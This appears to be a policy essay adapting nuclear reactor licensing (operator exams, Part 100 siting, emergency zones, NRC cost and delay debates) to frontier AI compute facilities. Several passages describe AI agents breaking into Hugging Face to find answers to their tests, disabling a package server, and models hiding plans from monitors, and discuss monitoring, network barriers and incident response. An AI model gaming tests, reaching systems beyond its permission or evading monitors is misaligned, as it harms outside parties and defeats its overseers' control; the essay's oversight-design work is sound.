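An AI simulator would be easier to build than a reactor simulator in one way, because a developer can run the same software on isolated machines, replay the logs of a real incident, and plant misbehaving agents among ordinary ones. But the next incident may look different from the simulated ones, which is a harder problem.

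The procedures written after Three Mile Island offer a partial answer. Run supervisors could learn to protect basic functions: agents stay inside their approved network, weights stay on listed machines, monitoring covers every action, and someone can stop the run. When OpenAI's agents knocked out the package server in July, a symptom-based procedure would have required the shift to keep them stopped until someone had read and explained their traffic, even if the known weaknesses had already been fixed.

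Licensing the people who launch training runs works only if monitoring reveals problems, because training a supervisor cannot make up for a monitor that misses them. A reactor that loses its cooling water will eventually show it in a temperature or pressure reading, but a model that hides its plans may trigger no alert.

### Keeping the exam current

The NRC changes its exams slowly. In September 2024, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* found the agency's oversight effective but identified gaps in the exam standard. The NRC agreed to fix them and set a target date of June 30, 2028. According to Anderson's *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (2026), the agency's review of the current edition, in use since March 2022, will run through 2027. An AI exam on that schedule would have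 gone years without covering the Hugging Face break-in.

General questions can also be wrong for a particular site. The NRC's 2024 review describes an exam whose writers took a question about a temperature sensor from an old national question bank. After the exam, they learned that the plant wired its sensors differently, so a fault would have produced a different reading. Two developers' monitoring systems probably differ more than two plants' sensors do.

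A written exam every two years would be enough for the license limits, the reporting rules, the supervisor's powers and the common ways that monitors fail, because these would change slowly. The practical test should be much more frequent. Before a new model is given any tools, each supervisor could take a short test on that model's monitoring system, with exercises drawn from recent incidents.

The developer would have to write most of these practical tests, since only its staff would know the system well. Power companies can already write their own reactor exams, subject to NRC approval. The agency would need to check that a candidate could fail each AI exercise.

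At nuclear plants under construction, future operators take their NRC exams before the plant is finished, so they have no completed plant to walk through and sometimes no simulator that copies it. A run supervisor would similarly have to qualify before anyone had seen how the new model behaved, and should take another test partway through the run.

### When agents start the runs

Part 55 was written for human operators, but AI agents now do some of the comparable work at AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these estimates, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is probably real.

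If only a licensed person could start or adjust a run, the developer would have to stop using agents for this work or have supervisors approve every action. Part 55's rule for trainees, which requires a licensed person to be present and directing them, would not work either, because nobody can follow thousands of agents at once.

A better rule would let agents start and adjust runs within limits a supervisor had signed. On the example campus, agents might start runs of up to 10^24 operations, about half an hour of the whole campus's capacity, with a combined cap of 10^25 a day. Runs that continued training the same model would count as one, so agents could not build a large run out of small ones. Agents could never change the monitors, the network barriers or the automatic stop.

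The NRC allows lighter licenses under Part 53 because the reactor would stay safe even if nobody responded. AI companies are handing work to agents without having shown the equivalent, that the network barriers and the automatic stop work even if the supervisor does nothing. A developer that wants higher limits for its agents should have to demonstrate this first.

Supervisors may also lose the skill to judge the work as agents take over more of it. Reactors have long had automatic controls, but the NRC's list of exercises still includes adjusting power and water flow by hand. The AI license could likewise require supervisors to set up and monitor a small training run several times a year without help from agents.

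## Siting and emergency planning

Operating limits and licensed crews are meant to prevent accidents. Reactor rules also prepare for accidents that happen anyway, by keeping most people away from the plant and requiring plans to protect those who live nearby. Both measures depend on distance, which offers very little protection against the main AI hazards.

### How Part 100 sets distances

A damaged reactor could release a cloud of radioactive gas and particles. The cloud spreads out as the wind carries it, so people farther away get a lower dose. In 1950 an advisory committee to the Atomic Energy Commission proposed keeping the public out of a circle around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The radius for a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat is about 17 miles. The commission accepted much shorter distances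 once companies enclosed their reactors in strong containment buildings.

Part 100 of the NRC's rules dates from 1962 and bases the distances on a calculated dose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, the applicant assumes that the core releases radioactive material. It then uses the containment's expected leak rate and the local weather to estimate the dose at each distance, and defines three boundaries:

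- The **exclusion area** is land the owner controls. Someone who stood at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem.
- The **low population zone** surrounds it. Someone who stayed at its outer edge until the whole cloud had passed would also receive no more than 25 rem. Few enough people may live there that the authorities could protect them.
- The **population center distance** is the distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

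A dose of 25 rem is 250 times the annual limit for a member of the public. The rule uses this dose to compare sites, not as an acceptable emergency dose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calculated dose is 25 rem at 1 mile and falls in inverse proportion to distance to the power of 1.5. It would be 8.8 rem at 2 miles and 0.8 rem at 10 miles. The low population zone could end at 1 mile, and the nearest town would have to be at least 1.33 miles away.

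The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation Factors for Stationary Power Reactor Site Applications* (1996) adds requirements for newer plants. The NRC generally prefers areas of low population density. Applicants must identify anything about the site that would seriously hinder emergency plans, and the site must allow adequate security. An early site permit can settle most of these questions in advance.

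### The 10-mile and 50-mile zones

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plans for two emergency planning zones around each large reactor. Within about 10 miles, the main danger is the passing radioactive cloud, and the plans cover evacuation, sheltering and warning sirens. Within about 50 miles, the main danger is contaminated food and water, so officials prepare to test milk and crops and stop the sale of any that are contaminated.

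The plant's owner and the state and local governments must all plan for emergencies. The owner must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the plans for the area outside the plant, and the NRC uses FEMA's findings to decide whether the public would have adequate protection. The owner and the local authorities normally hold a joint exercise every two years.

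### The Shoreham plant

In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island about 60 miles from Manhattan. The company received a construction permit in 1973. By 1980, when the NRC began requiring evacuation plans, the plant was well behind schedule and far over budget.

Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the Shoreham plant would have had to drive toward it to leave. On February 17, 1983, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could evacuate the area safely. Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any evacuation plan. The county and the state then refused to take part in planning.

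LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and advise the public. In February 1985 a state court ruled that the company had no legal authority to do police work. The NRC let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power that July, because a low-power accident would have released much less radioactive material.

The company held an evacuation exercise in February 1986 without the county or the state. FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned in April. He said his superiors had told him to delete from his report a statement that the exercise gave no reasonable assurance of public safety. A reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded later that month, and opposition to Shoreham grew.

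In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could approve a company's own emergency plan when governments refused to cooperate. The NRC assumed that officials would do their best in a real accident and generally follow the company's plan. In November 1988 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to help fill the gaps in such plans.

By then LILCO was negotiating to give up the plant. In February 1989 it agreed to sell it to the state for $1 and never run it commercially, in return for a series of electricity rate increases. The NRC issued a full-power license that April anyway. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and had run in tests for the equivalent of about two days at full power.

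Suffolk County had a serious argument about geography, but its refusal also gave people who opposed the plant for other reasons a way to stop it. The county had no legal veto, but it had one in practice because evacuation needed its police and roads. The 1987 rule later helped the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire get its license in 1990, although Massachusetts, whose border lay within 10 miles, had refused to take part in emergency planning. LILCO might also have won if it could have afforded to keep fighting.

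### Shrinking the zone to the fence

Under 10 CFR 50.160, a plant does not need a county evacuation plan if its emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) added this option because the agency had written its earlier requirements mainly for large water-cooled reactors. The option covers reactors that produce up to 1,000 megawatts of heat and reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

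Under the performance-based rule, the owner shows in drills and exercises that its staff can respond effectively, and has much more freedom over how they do it. According to the NRC's *Emergency preparedness*, the owner must also analyze nearby facilities that could interfere with the emergency plan, which would include a data center next to the reactor that powers it.

The size of the zone depends mainly on where the projected dose would exceed 1 rem over 96 hours, taking into account how likely each accident is. It also depends on where people would need to act immediately, without waiting for measurements. In the invented example above, the dose falls to 1 rem at about 8.5 miles. For a small reactor with little fuel, it could fall to that level inside the site fence. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports that the NRC accepted a method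 of this kind for NuScale's reactor, which could keep the zone within the site.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would go further by opening 50.160 to every type of reactor. It would set most emergency planning zones between 2 and 10 miles and let plants producing less than 300 megawatts of heat end their zones at the site boundary. A 2-mile zone has 4 percent of the area of a 10-mile one. The proposal would eliminate the 50-mile zone, although plans would still have to cover contaminated food and water. Applicants would no longer submit state and local plans. They would have to coordinate with those governments and describe that coordination, but FEMA would not review the description.

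The NRC argues that studies since 1978 have shown the 10-mile distance to be conservative, and that an automatic evacuation can do more harm than good. The evacuation around Fukushima supports the second point, since dozens of frail hospital patients died during or soon after it. But the NRC acknowledges in its proposal that estimates of where low doses occur can be off by kilometers, which could be more than the radius of a small zone. The agency treats this as a reason not to fix the boundary strictly by dose, but it could equally be a reason to keep a larger zone.

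The proposal would also drop a requirement that people not responsible for the emergency program review it. The NRC considers this requirement redundant because its own inspectors oversee the program. According to The Vanguard USA, the November rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards treats offsite preparedness as outside the committee's reviews.

The proposal would keep the preference for sparsely populated areas but let an applicant build in or near a denser one if an assessment showed that the benefits to society justified the added risk. One possible benefit is reusing a retired coal plant's power lines. Part 53 already allows this comparison, according to the eCFR. The NRC has not yet written guidance on how to make it, and it could easily favor building, because a whole region gets the electricity while the neighbors bear most of the risk.

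Reactors would also fall into two tiers. If the dose at the edge of the exclusion area would stay below 25 rem even with no safeguards working, the applicant could do a simpler study of earthquakes, floods and other site hazards.

### Why distance does not work for AI hazards

A drafter who applied this method to the example campus would have trouble at every step.

The first step, assuming a release, fails at once because a model has no fixed inventory to start from.

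The next step, calculating how the harm weakens with distance, does not work for stolen model weights, since a copy is identical to the original wherever it ends up. Sending a copy to another continent takes hardly longer than sending it next door, because a signal travels 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber in about a twentieth of a second.

The drafter then has to set a boundary around the people at risk. Radioactive material spreads with the wind, but an agent's task can determine which systems it attacks. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face to find solutions to their test. People living beside the example campus would be in no more danger from an escaped agent than anyone else with a similar computer.

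An emergency planning zone drawn on a network map, with the organizations that exchange data with the campus closest in, would help in deciding whom to call first. It would not mark a safe distance, because an agent with open internet access can reach nearly any public server directly.

The last step in a reactor emergency plan is to evacuate people nearby. Reactor accidents often develop over hours, which leaves time to do this. But model weights can be stolen before anyone can respond to an alert, and the harm may come months later, when someone uses the model.

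A remote site could meet every distance requirement in Part 100 without reducing the main AI risks. Remoteness might make a physical break-in harder to hide, but the police would take longer to arrive.

One provision of Part 100 does transfer to compute facilities. If reactors are connected so that an accident at one could affect another, the applicant must generally assume that all of them release radioactive material at the same time. An AI agency should likewise treat data halls or campuses that share a network as one facility.

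### Local effects of data centers

Several ordinary effects of a data center depend on its location. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) surveys how US authorities were handling them in May.

| Effect | Who feels it | How authorities handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Neighbors; it falls by roughly 6 decibels each time the distance doubles | Local zoning; Virginia requires a sound study before zoning for sites of 100 megawatts or more |
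| Exhaust from on-site gas turbines | People downwind | Air permits; the NAACP has sued xAI over turbines in Mississippi that it says lacked permits |
| Water use | Everyone who shares the river or aquifer | State permits; Florida has a new system for sites of 50 megawatts or more |
| Grid disturbance | Customers across the connected grid | Utilities and reliability regulators |

Noise and exhaust from a data center weaken with distance, as a radioactive cloud does, so a siting rule based on distance would work for them. Part 100 is therefore better suited to these emissions than to the risks from the models the data center runs.

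A large data center campus can destabilize the grid by disconnecting within seconds, because power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centers using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. Grid operators had to cut generation to keep the system stable.

On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid standards, issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on computational loads. The alert required grid companies to take seven actions covering monitoring, testing and operating controls. NERC also created a registration class for sites with at least 20 megawatts of connected capacity at a single high-voltage connection. Prisco expects these sites to have enforceable duties from 2027.

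Legislators in more than a dozen states had proposed moratoria on data center construction by May, but most of the bills failed, according to *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations* (Weinschenk, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it to protect a project that offered jobs in a struggling community. Weinschenk adds that states such as Virginia depend on tax revenue from data centers, and that if a campus leaves, other customers may have to pay for the power lines built for it.

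Local bans have fared better. Denver, the Missouri city of St. Charles and several Indiana counties adopted moratoria, and Monroe Township in New Jersey banned data centers. Prisco reports that local groups blocked or delayed more than $60 billion of investment, which exceeds the cost of the example campus.

### Whether an AI safety license should include them

There is a reasonable case for one license that covers everything. The operator would file one application, and the neighbors would get a federal hearing where they could raise noise and water as well as safety. Some safety and grid questions also overlap. If the safety license required the developer to pause five halls because an agent had misbehaved, and idle chips used a quarter of their normal power, demand would fall by 375 megawatts within seconds, causing the disturbance that NERC wants to prevent.

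The case against is stronger. An AI agency would have few experts in acoustics or groundwater, and local disputes could delay its safety decisions, just as an environmental review could. Opponents of a campus would have a reason to raise weak safety objections, and its supporters might dismiss sound ones as equally weak. At Shoreham, a safety requirement became the best available way to block the project.

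A statute licensing frontier compute facilities should say which questions remain with the states. Federal law reserves the radiation safety of reactors to the NRC, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had economic reasons for it. Without a similar division of authority, a county might write its own rules on AI agents, or an operator might claim that its federal license overrides local noise limits.

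The safety license should cover a local matter only if it affects AI safety. The operator could confirm that it holds its other permits, as the NRC's proposed general license for construction would require. The license would need a rule for pausing safely. Grid stability is no reason to delay a pause, because a developer can block the AI agents at once and keep the chips running meaningless arithmetic while their power use falls over several minutes.

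The license should also cover power cuts. Texas has rules for disconnecting sites of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. The network barriers and logging systems would need backup power that lasts longer than the agents' power supply.

The country where a campus is located matters most for safety. A US agency can inspect a data hall in Texas, and a US court can order the operator to disconnect it. They lack these powers over a campus abroad, where the local government might also force the operator to hand over the model weights. The developer's license should therefore list the countries where the developer may keep copies of the weights and require approval to add another.

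### Emergency planning for a compute facility

Reactor emergency planning lets people agree before an accident on who decides, who gets a warning and what they should do. That purpose does not depend on distance from the reactor. An AI license could require the same planning, although the warnings would mostly go to security staff at other companies.

The table sketches a plan for the example campus, with invented deadlines that run from the moment the run supervisor declares an incident.

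| Incident | Who gets notice | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|
| An agent or intruder passes one barrier but reaches nothing outside | Agency and facility operator, within 1 hour | Check the other barrier and list the outside systems within reach |
| An agent reaches an outside system without permission | The system's owner, within 15 minutes; the agency, within 1 hour | Disconnect the hall, and tell the owner which addresses and accounts to block |
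| A copy of the weights may have left | Agency and FBI, within 1 hour | Cut the connection, and ask hosting companies to remove any copies |

If the stolen model could help someone make a pathogen, the plan could also include warning companies that sell synthetic DNA, so that they could check their orders more closely.

Reactor crews have 15 minutes to classify an emergency after their instruments show one, and 15 more to notify the authorities. In those 30 minutes, 1,200 AI agents each taking one action every ten seconds would take 216,000 actions. The supervisor at a compute facility should therefore disconnect the hall before classifying the incident.

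A developer could keep tested contacts for its software suppliers, the outside services its agents may use, and any site that holds answers to its tests. Because it cannot keep contacts for every company on the internet, the agency could run a 24-hour line to reach the rest. Companies may hesitate to report an incident if the call could be used against them in court, so the statute could exclude the call as evidence of fault while still giving investigators access to the logs.

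The developer should have to show in drills that its plan works, as reactor licensees do under 50.160. The theft test proposed for month 5, which uses random numbers in place of real weights, could also serve as the first drill. The agency could then hold two unannounced drills a year. It would measure how long the developer took to notice the problem, disconnect the hall and reach someone at another company who has the authority to act.

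Other companies should be free to decline to take part in the drills. Agency staff could then stand in for them, so that no outsider could block the license as Suffolk County blocked Shoreham's plan. The NRC assumes that officials would respond in a real emergency, but that assumption is less reliable for private companies. A small company may have nobody awake to take the call, and the drills would show how often that happens.

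Warnings also have to reach the campus from outside. A reactor's crew usually learns of an accident before the neighbors do, but Hugging Face knew about the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI did. The agency could send the technical traces of any such attack to every licensed developer and require each to search its logs within a day. That would not have prevented the July break-in, which was over before Hugging Face announced it, but it could have stopped agents still at work elsewhere.

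## Keeping the licensing process from becoming slow and rigid

Many supporters of nuclear power hear "an NRC for AI" as a plan to stop AI. They blame the agency for making reactors slow and expensive to build, and they expect a similar agency to do the same to data centers.

### The charge against the NRC

The NRC opened in 1975, and the first commercial reactor to go from initial application to operation under it was Vogtle 3, in 2023. Reviews had begun to lengthen before the NRC opened. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) compares licensing before and after the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* ruling on environmental reviews. Construction permits issued before the ruling took 14 months on average, and those requested after it took 33. Operating licenses issued before the ruling took 21 months, and those under review when the court ruled took 46.

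The industry still complains about regulatory delay. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest operator of US nuclear plants, called it the industry's biggest problem and said that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

The charge becomes much more serious if it includes the harm from the power plants, many of them coal-fired, that ran in place of reactors. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. On that reasoning, an agency that kept reactors off the grid may have caused more deaths than its rules prevented.

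### How much of the cost came from regulation

If strict regulation made reactors expensive, costs should have risen faster in some countries than in others. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested this in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) by comparing the overnight costs, which leave out interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, more slowly in many other countries, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

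According to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's summary of its own paper, a single utility designs, builds, owns and runs all of South Korea's nuclear plants. In the United States, the St. Lucie 2 reactor took only six years to build, while other projects under the same regulator ran years late. Nordhaus argues in the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that policies, institutions and perhaps engineering cultures explain cost trends better than the technology does.

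Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the original paper hides much of the cost of slow projects by leaving out interest. They also point out that its South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited, and that costs rose from the 1970s in almost every other country. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, add that interest averages 46 percent of the upfront cost of a US reactor. They also found that the original paper gives the number of South Korean reactors as anything from 24 to 28.

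The critics are right about interest, but their point strengthens the case against slow regulation, because delay adds interest. Their doubts about South Korea weaken the best example of falling costs. The faster rise in U.S. costs is still hard to dismiss. It could reflect the problems blamed on the NRC, but it could also reflect dozens of utilities each building their own version of a plant.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 percent of the rise in the cost of one standard US reactor design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. For the containment building, about 30 percent of the rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 came from safety staff interrupting work on site, and roughly another 30 percent came from redesign and other research and development.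 Most of the rest came from falling productivity that no rule directly required. In one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor management left them without tools or materials or let crews get in one another's way.

The 30 percent figure covers only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost. It also leaves out redesigns that companies made partly to satisfy regulators. People often mistakenly quote it as the share of nuclear costs that regulation caused.

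*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models a whole plant, comparing a well-run US project of 1987 with a typical one. The typical project cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer. In the model, the regulator caused 22.2 percent of the extra cost, about $290 million, and 13 percent of the delay, a little over three months. Designers and managers caused 40.6 percent of the extra cost. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assigns the regulator all the rework that results from starting with an unfinished design, which probably overstates the regulator's share. But both projects had to follow the NRC's rules, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules cost even a well-run project.

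Together these studies suggest that regulation was a substantial cause of high costs but probably not the main one. Much of the extra cost came from unfinished designs and from changes during construction, no matter who requested the changes. An AI agency could avoid adding to these costs by keeping its requirements for a campus fixed while the operator builds it, except in an emergency.

Data centers may also avoid part of this problem. Koomey and colleagues distinguish technologies built on site, such as reactors, from those made in factories, such as solar panels, which tend to get cheaper. Chips, which are made in factories, account for most of the cost of the example campus. Rising construction costs are therefore a smaller risk to its operator than having a finished hall it cannot use.

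### What regulation costs a plant each year

The American Action Forum, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, has published two very different estimates of the annual regulatory burden on an average nuclear plant. *The Costs and Benefits of Nuclear Regulation* puts it at $8.6 million or more. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) puts it near $60 million, made up of about $10 million for compliance work, $20 million in NRC fees and $30 million in capital spending.

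The higher figure is $3.6 billion a year for the whole industry. US reactors produce about 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so regulation would add a little under half a cent to the cost of each one. That could close a barely profitable plant. But capital spending peaked in the years after Fukushima, when owners were buying emergency equipment, so it was higher than in a normal year. The think tank also reports that plants' operating costs rose with the number of NRC requirements, with a correlation above 0.9. This is weak evidence, because almost any two things that grew steadily over those years would show a similar correlation.

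Leaving one hall of the example campus idle for about 16 days would cost $60 million. Paperwork and fees on the scale of a reactor's would hardly matter to the operator, but a few months of delay would.

### Whether the oversight made reactors safer

Benson also asked whether longer reviews led to safer plants. Reactors that spent 1 percent longer in review for an operating license later reported about 0.4 percent fewer minor safety incidents a month. The comparison controls for the reactors' age, technical features and other factors, but Benson acknowledges that it does not show the reviews caused the difference. The NRC could not issue an operating license until a plant was nearly complete, so some reviews were long only because construction was late. Minor incidents are also an uncertain guide to the chance of a serious accident.

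In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used inspection records to estimate how many violations NRC inspectors missed, and found that some inspectors detected far more than others. A licensed plant's violation record therefore depended partly on who inspected it. An AI agency could send different inspectors to the same facility and compare what they found.

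Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examined reactors that regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in electricity markets. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, although some officials had feared that the new owners would cut corners. One reason may be that an unplanned shutdown costs a competitive company a lot of money. All the reactors stayed under NRC oversight, so the study cannot show what the owners would have done without it.

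Profit gives AI developers less reason to prevent weight theft than it gives reactor operators to prevent breakdowns, because a developer can keep selling access to a model after its weights are stolen, while a reactor that breaks down stops earning.

### Fees charged by the hour

Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas et al., 2026) reports that the agency charges about $318 per hour of a reviewer's time. Critics argue that billing by the hour gives the agency little reason to finish reviews quickly, and that startups must pay for the time spent on every extra question.

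Applicants often spend more on their own work than on fees. NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor on its design certification. Judging by the bills, some slow reviews involved little work. The American Action Forum lists a request to raise the output of the FitzPatrick reactor in New York that took the NRC 54 months and cost the owner $136,934 in fees. At today's hourly rate, that would pay for about 430 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's work. The rate was lower then, so the staff may have worked somewhat longer, but for most of the 54 months nobody can have been working on the request.

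An AI agency would have this problem only if Congress copied the fee system. The agency could instead charge a fixed price for each type of application and pay for its other work through a levy on licensed computing capacity. Suppose it employed 400 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and licensed the equivalent of ten example campuses. Each campus would owe $16 million a year, about what it loses when one hall sits idle for four days. Because the application fee would be fixed, the agency would not earn more by asking more questions. The levy should go to the Treasury, and Congress should set the agency's budget separately, so that the agency would not lose money by refusing a license.

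### Blame for accidents and for delay

Licensing officials have an incentive to be too cautious. They may lose their careers if a reactor they approve melts down, but they are rarely criticized for delaying a safe one by three years, because nobody can identify the people who would have breathed cleaner air. Economists make the same argument about drug regulators. This incentive is probably the most important of the proposed causes of slow licensing, since it would affect every decision an agency makes.

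The NRC has not always chosen the more cautious option. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. Owners, employees and customers complain when an existing plant is shut down, but few people speak up for a proposed one.

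An AI agency would face pressure both to approve facilities quickly and to be overly cautious. Developers are rich and have hundreds of millions of users, and their supporters can argue that any delay helps China, so officials would hear many complaints about delay. After a serious incident, the same officials could become unwilling to approve anything.

The licensing agency could publish how long each decision took and why, which would make delays visible. It could also review a sample of its refusals and license conditions each year to see which ones addressed a real problem. A separate body should investigate incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes, because the licensing agency would otherwise have to judge its own approvals.

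### Rules written for one type of reactor

Most of the NRC's detailed rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. When NuScale submitted a small water-cooled design, it had to work out which rules applied. According to Dave and colleagues, the NRC sent about 4,000 requests for information. The rules did not clearly define a "credible" event, so NuScale and the NRC argued about which accidents the design had to withstand. NuScale also changed its emergency cooling valves during the review, so the staff had to repeat work.

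Slow, rigid licensing would be a worse problem for AI than for reactors because AI changes faster. A rule written in 2023 would probably have focused on a single huge training run, and could easily have missed 1,200 agents cooperating through a package server in 2026.

The usual remedy is to state the required result and let the applicant choose the method, as the NRC does in Part 53. But NuScale's argument over credible events shows that a general standard can also cause delay if its main terms are vague. Congress ordered a new framework for all reactor types in January 2019, but the NRC did not finish Part 53 until March 2026. An AI statute should define the required results, such as no unauthorized copy of the weights leaving the site. The agency could publish examples of acceptable methods within a few months and drop any method that stopped working. Companies could get approval quickly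 by following a published method, or they could propose their own.

### Doses as low as reasonably achievable

The NRC limits a nuclear worker's radiation dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. For about 50 years it has also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits, a principle known as ALARA. The requirement is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

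Suppose a company could install shielding that would spare a plant's workers a total of 10 person-rem. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, so the benefit is $52,000. Under the principle, the shielding would be reasonable at $40,000 but not at $100,000.

Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle has no stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper than its rivals, companies can afford more protection and regulators can call it reasonable. A fixed dollar value for each person-rem avoided would prevent this, but only if inspectors kept to it. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports the agency's own complaints, including inconsistent practice, subjective enforcement and spending that did not meaningfully improve safety.

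In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, and keep the dose limits. Companies would have to take more precautions as expected doses came closer to the limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation physicist Emily Caffrey agrees that people differ about what is reasonable. In the same article, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticized the NRC, says companies would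 lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public.

Nieh's speed-limit comparison is weaker than it looks, because most US states require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that speed unsafe. The NRC also decided to keep the linear no-threshold model, although the president had asked it to reconsider. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency found science does not currently support a dose below which radiation is certainly safe. If so, reducing a dose that is already legal still has some value. The agency's difficulty is deciding how much a company should pay for that reduction, which it could have resolved by enforcing a fixed value.

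An AI agency would very likely have the same problem, because "reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable" is easy to write into a statute. The two-yearly review suggested earlier for the example campus includes a duty of this kind. Nobody can quantify the benefit of a second monitoring system, so inspectors could keep asking for more. The duty should therefore apply only at the scheduled review. The agency would publish a list of the improvements it wanted, and an operator that made them would have met the duty until the next review.

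### Contested hearings

Opponents of a reactor can ask for a hearing, and critics see these hearings as a way to run up costs. A 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, which Benson summarizes, looked at objections to construction permits. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet cases with an objection about preventing or containing accidents took 11.2 months longer than others, and those with one about the environmental review took 6.4 months longer. Purely procedural objections had no clear effect.

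Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the agency's own doubts about safety issues that the objections had identified, and that legal maneuvering mostly failed. Benson found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a state government's participation was associated with a 9 percent longer wait for an operating license. Neither result shows that hearings were useless or that they were the main cause of delay.

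The NRC kept some protections for opponents in its November 2026 hearing rule. According to National Law Review, it dropped plans to limit who could represent a group without a lawyer and to require opponents to argue their whole case before the agency had accepted it.

An AI agency could limit the delay by leaving noise and water regulation to the states and holding security hearings after the first data hall opens. Much of the evidence in those hearings would be secret, so the agency could appoint lawyers with security clearances to argue against an application, much as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appoints outside advisers in some cases.

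### The reform program

Congress and the president have tried to address most of these causes. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to set target schedules and to notify Congress when a safety evaluation was badly delayed. It also capped the annual fees of operating reactors and required the framework that became Part 53. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactors and required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 added fixed deadlines, caps on fees and a review of nearly all the agency's rules.

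The table shows where the main rules stood in late November 2026.

| Rule | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Licensing route for any reactor type | In force since April 29 |
| Environmental exclusions | No environmental assessment for many routine actions | In force since April 29 |
| General environmental findings | Applicants can reuse conclusions on common issues | In force since May 26 |
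| Federal test data | Applicants can rely on Energy Department and military tests | Final, effective November 25 |
| Contested hearings | Deadlines and three tracks | Final, for proceedings announced from December 3 |
| Advisory committee | Fewer required reviews | Effective February 1, 2027, unless significant objections arrive |
| Radiation protection | Drops ALARA | Proposed |
| July licensing overhaul | Rewrites much of Parts 50 and 52 | Proposed |
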